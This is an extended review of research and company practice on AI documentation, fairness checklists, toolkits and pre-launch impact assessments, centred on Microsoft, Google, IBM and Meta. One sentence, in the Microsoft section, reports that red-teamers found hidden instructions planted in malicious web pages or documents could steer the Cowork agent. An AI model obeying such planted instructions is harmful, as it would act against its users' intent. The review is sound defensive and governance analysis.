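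Nine of the 24 interviewees had used published templates such as model cards. Several people found questions about later effects and misuse particularly hard to answer, as Heger and colleagues' participants had. One interviewee had shortened a template because it had too many questions, some of them hard to answer. Cutting questions is sensible if they don't apply, but a team that drops whatever is hard to answer will probably drop the questions about harm.

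Big companies had many more models to document, and the people who understood the older ones had often changed teams or left. One interviewee said a document was difficult to update because the model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had then left the company.

Some employers got documents written by requiring them for reviews before launch, counting them among a project's deliverables, or assigning them as tasks in the team's work-tracking system. One engineer said that finishing the task was its own reward. This gives developers a good reason to complete a document, but they would get the same reward for a careless one.

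Chang and Custis recruited people whose jobs already involved documentation, partly through their own contacts. Companies that don't attempt documentation may face worse obstacles, or may not see the point of it.

### What readers take in

Documentation can be complete and honest but still hard for readers to understand or use. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied a model card for software that labels sentences as positive or negative, taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All ten experts they consulted doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand an ordinary model card or know how to act on it.

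The researchers then showed the card to 20 such analysts, who used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it. Almost half couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into general categories, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident in their answers.

Next, the analysts tried an interactive card that the researchers had designed. It had a plain summary, definitions, warnings and charts of the model's accuracy for different groups. Users could also type in their own sentences to see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 found this version easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

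Every analyst saw the ordinary card first, however, so they had already spent part of an hour learning about the model before they reached the interactive one. They had also just watched its makers demonstrate it. The comparison is probably biased toward the interactive card, but that bias doesn't easily explain the confusion over the ordinary one. Many of the features people liked, such as the warnings and plain language, would work just as well on a static page.

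Better presentation helped much less with ethics. Only four analysts said that the interactive card's ethically challenging examples could stimulate discussion. One analyst asked how anybody could know which uses were unintended. Another understood "bias" as a technical term for how a model fits its data, unrelated to discrimination. Crisan and colleagues conclude that the material on ethics, safety and unintended uses was too ambiguous for people to act on.

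One analyst imagined opening six or seven interactive cards at once to rule out unsuitable models. Another said the card would be a "godsend" for getting a machine-learning tool through the many steps of company approval. A clearer card might therefore stop a team from adopting a bad model, or help it get approval for a model it already wants.

To have an effect, documentation first has to be read. One analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds. A data scientist interviewed by Heger and colleagues said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. A practitioner who spoke to Chang and Custis had the impression that most clients call technical support before reading the documentation. These individual remarks can't show how common it is to skim or skip documentation, but they come from different kinds of workplace.

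Asking the author may even be wiser than reading the document. If developers mention more problems aloud than they write down, as Nunes and colleagues' study suggests, a colleague who meets with the author could learn of a concern that the model card omits. The document would still have helped if it gave the colleague a reason to ask. But this works only while the author is available. One of Heger and colleagues' participants described hurriedly questioning a colleague who was about to retire. A customer or outside auditor may have only the document.

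### Attention and action

There is some evidence that the right material makes people look harder for problems. Boyd's datasheet seems to have done so for at least a few participants, as did the surprising stories in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. But Boyd's experiment ended before anyone built anything.

Fewer studies examine what people choose after reading documentation, and several recent ones measure something else, such as which document readers prefer. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, practitioners compared original model cards with restructured ones for three language models. About 94% of responses favoured the new format for quick understanding, and about 97% named it as the version the respondent would consult. But participants didn't have to choose a model, and a reader who prefers the clearer card might still pick the same model.

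Hugging Face records show what people download, but not why. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined which features of a model's documentation are associated with its popularity. Important features included the length of the model card and material that helps people understand the model, try it, find related code and cite it. Of 18 popular cards the researchers read closely, 12 explicitly discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. Good documentation may attract users, but well-funded teams can also afford to produce both better models and longer cards, and the makers of an already popular model have more reason to improve its card.

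In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), researchers inspected the model cards of 500 models and tested the models. Those with fuller cards performed slightly better on the whole, but some with thorough cards did badly, so a developer who chose the best-documented model would not reliably get the best one.

The best evidence about choices is still Rao and colleagues' experiment with risk reports, but its participants had nothing to lose by being cautious, and employees may. One of Boyd's participants said it was important to be able to speak up without losing your job. At the company that Heger and colleagues studied, a data scientist said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Boyd recommends making ethical work part of job descriptions, performance reviews and promotions.

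## Fairness and ethics checklists in product teams

Companies hope that an ethics checklist will make teams consider harms that nobody would otherwise mention. Surgeons and pilots used checklists long before AI teams did. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports that one high-profile AI ethics checklist was inspired by the work of the surgeon Atul Gawande. Gawande helped run a study in which deaths almost halved after hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. But when hospitals across a Canadian province adopted such checklists, deaths hardly changed.

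### Surgery and aviation

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. At each pause they confirmed aloud that they had taken basic precautions, such as checking the patient's identity or counting the sponges. Everyone in the room also gave their name and role before the incision.

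From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. They adjusted for differences such as patients' ages and the type of surgery.

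| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Both falls in Haynes and colleagues' study were statistically significant, but neither fall in Ontario was. The Ontario data are consistent with a change in the odds of death between a 20% fall and a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little there but almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

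Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 99% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. The Hospitalist covered his editorial on the study in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The observations in Colorado are another reason to doubt the reported figures.

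Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. Urbach and colleagues think selection of some kind, rather than proper use of the checklist, probably explains much of the difference. For example, staff may be most likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger.

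The hospitals in the 2009 study also had more help than those in Ontario. Each had a local leader for the project, support from its administrators and a visit from the main researchers. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and people may work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room didn't explain the improvement, but staff could have known about the study even when no observer was there.

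Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. Among the hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four in lower-income countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in high-income countries, where the drop could be due to chance. But less room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because complications also fell significantly in the high-income countries' hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

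Later research hasn't settled whether surgical checklists improve patient outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports inconsistent benefits from the WHO checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them a randomised trial. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, links use of the checklist to fewer deaths but not to significantly fewer infections. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links use of a heart surgery version to 62% lower mortality. Careful teams may complete more checklists and lose fewer patients, so these associations can't show how much the checklist contributed.

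Checklists probably help some surgical teams, but the evidence from Ontario suggests that requiring hospitals to adopt them doesn't reliably save lives.

 

AI teams face a harder problem than surgeons do because they have no comparable count to show that a product is fair. In surgery, a nurse can count sponges, and a hospital can count how many patients die within 30 days.

Checklists were already widespread in aviation when several airliners crashed in the 1980s after crews misused them. In *Cockpit Checklists*, their field study report, Degani and Wiener note that accident investigations often cited checklist misuse or non-use as a major factor. NASA research found social reasons for this as well as faults in the checklists' physical design, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023).

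Madaio and colleagues recount that flight crews skipped checklist items, or bundled several together, when they thought other checks already covered them, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines rarely adapted them to the way their own crews worked.

### The Microsoft fairness checklist

Madaio and colleagues wanted to consult AI teams before giving them a checklist. They worked with 48 practitioners, including product managers, data scientists and designers, at 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, where they showed participants a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a fairness checklist.

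Two rounds of workshops followed, with 19 participants in the first and 21 in the second. Participants put sticky notes beside checklist items they wanted to change and coloured dots beside items that would be especially easy or hard for their teams. In the second round, they also discussed storyboards (sketched scenes) of good and bad ways to use the checklist at work.

The participants discussed how a team might use a checklist. The researchers didn't follow any product to release, and they left trials with working teams for later.

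The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages of a product's life and suggests existing meetings where a team could go through the items. The table paraphrases one item from each stage.

| Stage | Suggested occasion | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meeting to approve a product idea | Consider whether the system should exist, and whether it needs AI |
| Define | Design review | Decide how to measure fairness and how much deviation is acceptable |
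| Prototype | Go or no-go discussion | Test with varied users, even if the system meets the fairness criteria |
| Build | Review before shipping | Check the production system against the fairness criteria |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Decide how the team will choose when to shut the system down |
| Evolve | Regular product review | Watch for unexpected groups of users and for attacks |

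If a team can't reduce a harm it has found, it is supposed to document why, make contingency plans and "consider aborting development". This wording recurs throughout the checklist, and it prompts teams to discuss cancellation at an early meeting, when stopping would waste little work. But a team can consider cancelling, write down its reasons for continuing, and launch the product unchanged.

The checklist also has no pass mark. According to its introduction, completing the items won't guarantee fairness, and teams are welcome to add, revise or remove them. Teams set their own fairness criteria at the Define stage. These criteria could still constrain a release if a team commits to a limit before seeing any test results and somebody else holds the team to it.

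### What practitioners wanted and feared

Participants in the 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues said that fairness work depended on whoever happened to care. One person felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no checkpoint for raising concerns. Others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. Several compared a checklist to the "big red button" in software security, and one asked how to give everybody such a button without labelling them troublemakers.

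Participants also hoped a checklist would protect time for fairness work. One said that teams always have more priorities than time, and that they first drop tasks that aren't part of an official process. Another suggested showing a vice president a quarterly list of product managers, each marked green, yellow or red for fairness.

Participants wanted the checklist to fit their existing meetings and to come with examples. Most didn't know how they would get the opinions of the different groups a product might affect, and several said it would be hard to monitor fairness after launch, when their teams typically tracked things like revenue and speed but not fairness. The researchers kept the checklist items on both tasks, hoping to encourage companies to change.

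Participants mainly feared that a team would finish the checklist and think it had guaranteed fairness. One had seen the same mistake in software security, where people thought they were safe once they had checked everything off, "and they were not good." Another said companies often reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

Some participants worried that numerical targets would be easy to game. The researchers left such targets out, which makes the checklist harder to game. It also makes the checklist harder to enforce, because a reviewer can't easily reject a product for failing an item that only requires the team to scrutinise something.

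Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but they were volunteers and probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. One participant said, "I get paid to go fast," and any checklist would have to work against that pressure.

### Adapting the checklist to a particular product

Teams need to adapt a general checklist before they can use it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the Microsoft checklist to their own products while thinking aloud. Participants also sketched how their teams had adapted a checklist or would adapt one. Only three had used the Microsoft checklist before, and one had used DrivenData's, so many answers were about what people expected to do.

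Participants mostly expected product, program or project managers to adapt the checklist, because they already handled other compliance work. The manager would ask data scientists which parts applied. A few participants also wanted to involve outside experts. One, who worked on health products, listed clinicians, nurses and the person who sends out the bills.

Participants described changes such as adding rules for their industry, including American privacy law for patient records. One participant wanted to group the items by theme instead of by stage. That participant also suggested adding fairness questions to an existing privacy review, because colleagues were tired of reviews. This might get the questions answered, but Madaio and colleagues warn that attention to privacy could displace attention to fairness.

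Some checklist items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant loved the question of who would gain or lose power because of a system, but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" A manager can assign someone to compare error rates, but it is much less clear what they would ask someone to do about power.

The study gives less detail about what teams dropped. One participant asked whether a team could bypass irrelevant stages, and Madaio and colleagues report that decisions about what to keep, change or remove were often contentious. But they don't list the items that teams removed. A list would help show whether teams cut items because they didn't apply or because they were inconvenient.

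Removing sections from a documentation template can cause problems later, even when the removal is sensible at the time. In a case described in the 2024 paper, one team adapted a template to a dataset and then reused it for another dataset that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out.

Adapting the checklist had benefits. One participant's team discussed its ethics checklist at the start of each project, sometimes as part of a half-day meeting. When somebody later asked why a model included race or gender, colleagues could point to that discussion. In one case, the team had included this information because it couldn't otherwise measure the model's effects on different groups.

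Participants didn't know who had the authority to decide whether to go ahead after a test had found that a system worked worse for some people. One wanted a trained adviser who could examine the completed checklist and say, "I don't know if we should go forward." Another feared that people would treat an ethics checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer made every project complete one.

Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on what people remembered or chose to tell them, and recommend watching teams adapt checklists over time. They also point out that many teams now build on large models that others trained. These teams join the process halfway through and may have no say over the decisions that the checklist's early stages cover.

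### Fairness toolkits and false reassurance

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that measure differences in how a model treats groups of people and provide ways to reduce them. Developers can use them much like checklists, by running the tests and then treating fairness as settled. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied 30 practitioners to see how often this happened.

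Twenty of the practitioners already knew one of two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360. They worked on one task, predicting which hospital patients would soon be readmitted. The other ten did the same task without a toolkit, received a tutorial on one of the two, and then did a similar task, predicting people's use of medical services.

Before the tutorial, these ten participants didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed how their models might treat people unfairly and how to balance fairness against accuracy. One said they had learned from the experience that "there's bias everywhere". Toolkits can evidently help beginners notice fairness problems.

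But 12 of the 30 participants trusted the toolkits uncritically. They ran every available measure without considering what each one meant, and declared a model satisfactory if certain numbers looked good, often on measures they had picked arbitrarily. These 12 included six of the 10 beginners, four of the nine people with some experience of fairness work, and two of the 11 most experienced. One participant expressed "faith" in the toolkit, provided it implemented the techniques correctly.

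An invented example shows how relying on one fairness measure can mislead a team. Suppose a hospital's model flags 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for extra care. Statistical parity difference, which compares the share of each group that the model flags, is zero, so the model looks fair. But suppose 20 people in each group need the care, and the model flags 16 of those men and only eight of those women. It misses 20% of the men who need care and 60% of the women. A developer who checked only statistical parity difference would not see this gap and would release the model.

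A better measure would catch that error, but some harms don't show up in any comparison between groups. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider such harms, which include invading people's privacy to get training data and building a system that nobody should build.

The study can't show how much of the beginners' progress came from the software, because they had also received a tutorial, practised on an earlier task and answered an interviewer's questions about harm. No comparison group did the second task without a toolkit. The participants knew they weren't building a product for real patients, so the 12 who accepted the numbers uncritically might have taken more care at work, or less under a deadline.

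Some evidence suggests that deadlines contribute to the misuse of fairness toolkits. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners try toolkits for the first time and surveyed 56 others. They attribute misuse largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work.

### Whether starting a conversation is enough

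Madaio and colleagues argued in 2020 that an AI ethics checklist may be most useful for prompting discussion that wouldn't otherwise take place. If so, it may not matter that the items are vague or that none of them can block a launch.

Madaio and colleagues take structural engineering as their model, where checklists make sure that the right people have met and discussed risks that nobody could have listed in advance. Fairness does seem more like that than like a routine check such as counting sponges after surgery. But they acknowledge that little research has examined whether engineering checklists work, and that this research typically relies on simulations.

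Haynes and colleagues' study of a surgical checklist offers weak evidence that conversation helps. The study tracked six precautions, such as giving antibiotics at the right time. At one hospital, teams took all six for about 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better adherence to those precautions can't explain the improvement. The new team briefings might, but so might other checklist items or the extra care people take during a study.

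The Ontario results are a reason not to rely on conversation alone. Urbach and colleagues accept that checklists may improve communication and teamwork, but any such benefits in Ontario didn't meaningfully improve the measured outcomes.

In AI, discussion does seem to make people notice more. One participant in Balayn and colleagues' study credited a change in perspective to the whole discussion with the interviewer, not just the toolkit. Direct questions had a similar effect in Boyd's experiment. These results support having such discussions, but they also suggest that teams could have them without a checklist.

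The best answer to that objection is that busy teams cancel meetings that nobody requires, so a checklist might make sure the conversation happens. Even then, the people in the conversation may not make the decision. Balayn and colleagues' participants often said that they could draw attention to harms but that whoever had requested the model had the final say on using it.

An experiment could test whether using a checklist changes what teams release more than simply discussing possible harms does. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to use a checklist, some to hold a meeting about possible harms without one, and the rest to carry on as usual. They would record which concerns first came up in the discussion, who took responsibility for them, and what the team changed before release. The groups would need similar approval requirements, since people may take a discussion more seriously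 when somebody can stop the launch.

If the teams with checklists raised more concerns but launched the same products as the other teams, the checklist would have prompted discussion without making the products safer. If the teams that only held a meeting changed their products as often as the teams with checklists, companies could hold the meeting without the checklist. The results would support the reply if the teams with checklists made more worthwhile changes than both other groups, and if records showed that those changes came from concerns people first raised while discussing the checklist items.

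Companies may already have useful records from older checklists. One participant in the 2020 study said that teams at their company once wouldn't delay a launch over accessibility problems, but that "now they definitely block shipping". Launch records could show whether that is true, and whether the change came with the accessibility checklist or only after managers started enforcing it.

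## Impact assessments and approval before launch

An approval requirement is harder to get around than a checklist, because a team can discuss every item on a checklist and still launch its product unchanged. Some large companies base approval on an impact assessment, which reviewers use to decide what has to happen before launch. Microsoft's process is the best documented, because the company has published its rules, its form and some yearly figures.

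### How Microsoft reviews a product

Under the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft published in June 2022, the company's teams fill in an impact assessment while they are still working out what a product should do. A team that wants to sell software for transcribing conversations between doctors and patients, for example, must cover the software's possible benefits, misuse and harms.

The answers determine how much scrutiny the project gets. Microsoft's template has three triggers for what the company calls a Sensitive Uses review:

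- The system could affect someone's legal status or their access to things like credit, education, employment, housing or healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could threaten human rights.

The team must consider misuse as well as intended use. A wrong drug dose in a transcript could injure a patient, so the team must report its project to the Office of Responsible AI, the central group that oversees the policy. The team must also check the project against a list of Restricted Uses, on which the company has set specific limits.

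This process depends on the team recognising the harm its system could cause. If the team decides that a transcription error couldn't seriously hurt anyone, it can answer "no" to all three triggers, and the specialists may never hear about the project.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes what happens after an employee reports a case. A Responsible AI Champ, an employee who helps colleagues apply the policy, gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved. The champ assesses how the system would affect people and looks for guidance in similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group. The page's example concerns three proposed uses of face recognition. Relying on past cases saves time and keeps decisions consistent, but a mistake in an early case could be repeated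 in later ones.

Under the 2022 Standard, teams also set "Responsible Release Criteria", targets the system should meet before release. For fairness, a team identifies the groups that might get worse service, then sets a minimum performance level for every group and a maximum gap between groups. The transcription team might require the software to get at least 95% of words right for every group, with a gap of no more than two percentage points between groups. If the software gets 97% right for native English speakers but only 93% for everyone else, it misses both targets.

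The team must then reconsider the design, including the training data, and try to improve the results. If a gap remains, the team records any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as background noise, and tells customers about the gap. These fairness rules don't require the team to delay the launch until the software meets the targets. Similarly, if a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it.

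The rule on whether a system is fit for its intended uses is stricter. If evidence shows that it isn't fit for one of them, the team must either stop promoting that use and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Reviewers may still be able to hold back a product that has missed its targets, since they see the assessment again before each new release stage. But the form doesn't make this easy, because its sign-off table has no column for approving or rejecting the product. The table has space only for the reviewer's name, the date, comments, and confirmation that people with different expertise worked on the document.

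Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the Standard now has separate requirements for models, platforms and finished applications. It also has requirements for particular cases, such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations. The rules for using other companies' AI applications prohibit deployments in restricted categories.

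The review also now starts with a small set of factual questions, and software sends employees the requirements that match their answers. This should spare a team working on a spelling checker from answering questions meant for medical software. But a wrong answer could lead to too light a review of a risky product, which is presumably why Microsoft added quality checks at the same time.

### What Microsoft's case counts leave out

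From July 2025 to June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review. More than 450 cases went through the Sensitive Uses programme, about a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Of those custom systems, about a fifth were for healthcare and life sciences and a tenth for financial services.

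The company reviews many products, but these figures don't measure what the reviews achieve. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these products its reviewers refused, delayed or changed, how long the reviews took, or how often executives overruled a reviewer. The totals could be the same if reviewers had approved everything within ten minutes. The report describes the 2,500 as reviews, releases and submitted cases in different places, so it isn't clear how many reached customers.

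Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's claim that it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. How significant that is depends on whether Microsoft refused a few of the 1,900 cases or a few hundred.

Microsoft is building more AI products, and more of them qualify for Sensitive Uses review. Copilot Cowork, for example, qualified because it is an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings on a user's behalf. The growing number of cases therefore doesn't show that reviewers have become stricter.

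The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, identified several risks in Cowork, including hidden instructions to the agent in malicious web pages or documents. The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork asks for permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given it, and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

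Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, also had a Sensitive Uses review. The reviewers and the product team worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough about the user. Someone who mentions calf pain might not think to mention a recent long flight. The team designed it to ask follow-up questions and favour credible sources, and had more than 250 clinicians and some members of the public evaluate it. In May 2026, the company released it to selected American adults, to match the people who had taken part in its research.

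Reviews are supposed to produce safeguards and restrictions like these. But the report doesn't describe what either team had planned before its review, so nobody outside the company can tell which ones the review added. The teams might have chosen them anyway, since any competent team building a medical chatbot would worry about bad sources, and Microsoft often releases products in stages.

A third case gives better evidence of a late change, although testing prompted it. Testers found that asking MAI-Image-1, an image generator, for something like "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user hadn't asked for. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. The company's rules may have led to that test, but a team releasing an image generator would have strong reasons to check for child safety anyway.

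Microsoft chose all three examples, and all three products launched. A product that reviewers had cancelled would be stronger evidence of their power, but a company has little reason to publicise one.

### Products that reviewers stopped or restricted

In Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described products their companies had turned down, held back or restricted. Panels of executives and other leaders made these decisions, and Reuters doesn't mention a written impact assessment in any of the cases.

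In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to help it decide whom to lend money to. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, concluding that the system would have to learn from past lending and might repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other creditworthiness deals until Google could resolve the problem.

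Internal review probably changed this decision. Google had a willing customer and expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year, so the obvious commercial choice was to accept. Reuters doesn't mention any public criticism of the project. But a lending system that discriminated could have led to lawsuits and bad publicity, and the committee may have considered those risks too. The committee also told the sales team that Google hoped to offer credit products someday.

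Google's company-wide review council also held back new services that would read people's emotions, partly because facial cues for emotion differ across cultures. The cloud business already had a tool that sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A second ethics committee placed that tool under review in 2021, six years after its release. The council may well have stopped new products, but an older one that raised the same concern had long been on sale.

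Reviewers at Microsoft seem to have had a large effect on Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The product could help people with impaired speech, but it could also help someone fake a politician's voice. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. Reuters reports that Microsoft fully released it in February 2021, but required staff to verify the speaker's consent and a team with specially trained members to approve each purchase.

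Commercial judgement alone doesn't easily explain why Microsoft kept a finished technology from most customers for two years. Public concern about deepfakes may have contributed, and Microsoft might have restricted the product even without a formal panel. But according to Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, the panel turned that concern into specific conditions of sale.

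The evidence from IBM is weaker. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked the company to adapt its face recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board declined, reasoning that people could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy. Six months later, the company announced that it was leaving the face recognition business. If IBM was already losing interest in the technology, it may have given up little by refusing one client.

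In June 2022, Microsoft restricted products it was already selling. Crampton announced in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022) that the company would retire facial analysis features that inferred people's emotions, gender, age and other attributes. Microsoft closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept some of these features in Seeing AI, an app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

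In this case, outside criticism came before the restrictions. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, were much worse at identifying the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. Crampton credited experts inside and outside the company with pointing out that scientists don't agree on how to define emotions, and that guesses about people's emotions may not hold across regions and groups. The company announced the restrictions alongside the 2022 Standard, so its new rules may have helped it act on years of criticism, but they hadn't kept the features off the market.

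There is no good evidence that a form changed the outcome in any of these cases. All the panels had the authority to refuse a client or attach conditions to a sale. A written assessment might have helped them by setting out the facts, but they could have learned the same facts in a meeting.

Most of the evidence also comes from people who ran the reviews for their job and could choose their best examples. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly independent and transparent company committees might be the best solution, but that he didn't think they were realistic.

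### Reviewers without authority or time

Many people who work on responsible AI can't stop a product. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in industry whose projects dealt with fairness or other responsible-AI concerns. The most common problems interviewees described were a lack of accountability, poorly informed performance trade-offs, and incentives that didn't match the goals of responsible AI. Decision-makers typically reacted only to outside pressure.

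If that is typical, an internal assessment may matter most after a journalist or regulator starts asking questions, because a reviewer who raised a concern months earlier could then point to the document and be taken seriously. The same document might have no effect if nobody outside the company noticed the problem.

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop during a large machine learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to let people at several levels of an organisation veto a project. Someone could then halt a risky launch without first convincing a senior executive. One overcautious person could also block a useful product, so a company would need a way to settle disagreements. The recommendation reflects what people in the field wanted, and the study didn't test whether vetoes lead to better products.

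Ethics staff who have no veto have to persuade people. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and found that the companies had decoupled their ethics policies from their practices and results.

The workers faced three main obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so it was hard to get ethics work prioritised. Managers rewarded progress they could measure, and the effects of ethics work are hard to measure. For example, it is harder to count the people a safeguard protected than to count new users. Companies also reorganised their teams often, which cut ethics workers off from the knowledge and relationships they depended on. A product manager who had agreed to fix a problem, for instance, might no longer be on the team by launch.

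Ali and colleagues conclude that people take on great personal risk when they raise ethical concerns, especially if they are from marginalised backgrounds. A reviewer who must stay on good terms with product teams may therefore object only in the worst cases, or word objections so gently that a manager misses the point. The assessment would then look much like one for a harmless product.

Both studies rely on interviews, and ethics staff may see an obstacle in what a product manager considers reasonable disagreement. The interviews can't show how often reviewers were right or how often their objections fail. But the accounts fit the cases at Google and Microsoft, where the panels either included senior people or could consult them.

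Microsoft has tried to give its reviewers the backing of senior executives. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a council that meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. This could make speaking up less risky, but the report doesn't say how many people have used the policy or what happened to them.

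Reviewers need time to read cases as well as authority. Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases over about 250 working days is about ten a day. Fifty reviewers could manage that but five could not, and the report doesn't say how many people handled the cases.

A better template for impact assessment reports could save reviewers some time. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed one with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*. They based it on the EU's AI Act and two sets of voluntary guidance. Companies increasingly need these reports for regulators as well as for their own managers.

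The researchers tested the template by writing a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company and showing it to eight of the company's practitioners and five compliance experts. These readers thought the report contained the necessary information and covered the system's broad impacts. They could also imagine using the template while designing a product, well before the final compliance check.

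This is useful evidence that the finished report made sense to the people who would have to use it. But the researchers wrote the report themselves, so the evaluation couldn't show how well a hurried product team would complete the template. It also measured readers' opinions, and nobody had to decide whether to release the meeting assistant.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has dealt with the shortage of reviewers' time by giving much of the work to AI. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) described internal documents on a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. These assessments consider whether changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could compromise privacy, harm children, or spread false or violent content. Most of the products aren't new AI models, but some changes affect the algorithms that choose what people see.

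| | Earlier process | Process in the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Human reviewers assess the product | The team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from AI |
| Human review | Happens by default | Happens in some cases, such as new kinds of risk or when the team asks for it |
| Before launch | Reviewers must approve | The team verifies that it has met the requirements set by the AI |

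The biggest change, in the last row, is that product teams now usually confirm their own compliance, whereas they used to need permission from someone outside the team. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company evaluates them on how quickly they launch products, not primarily on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks."

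Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes the company as saying it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme.

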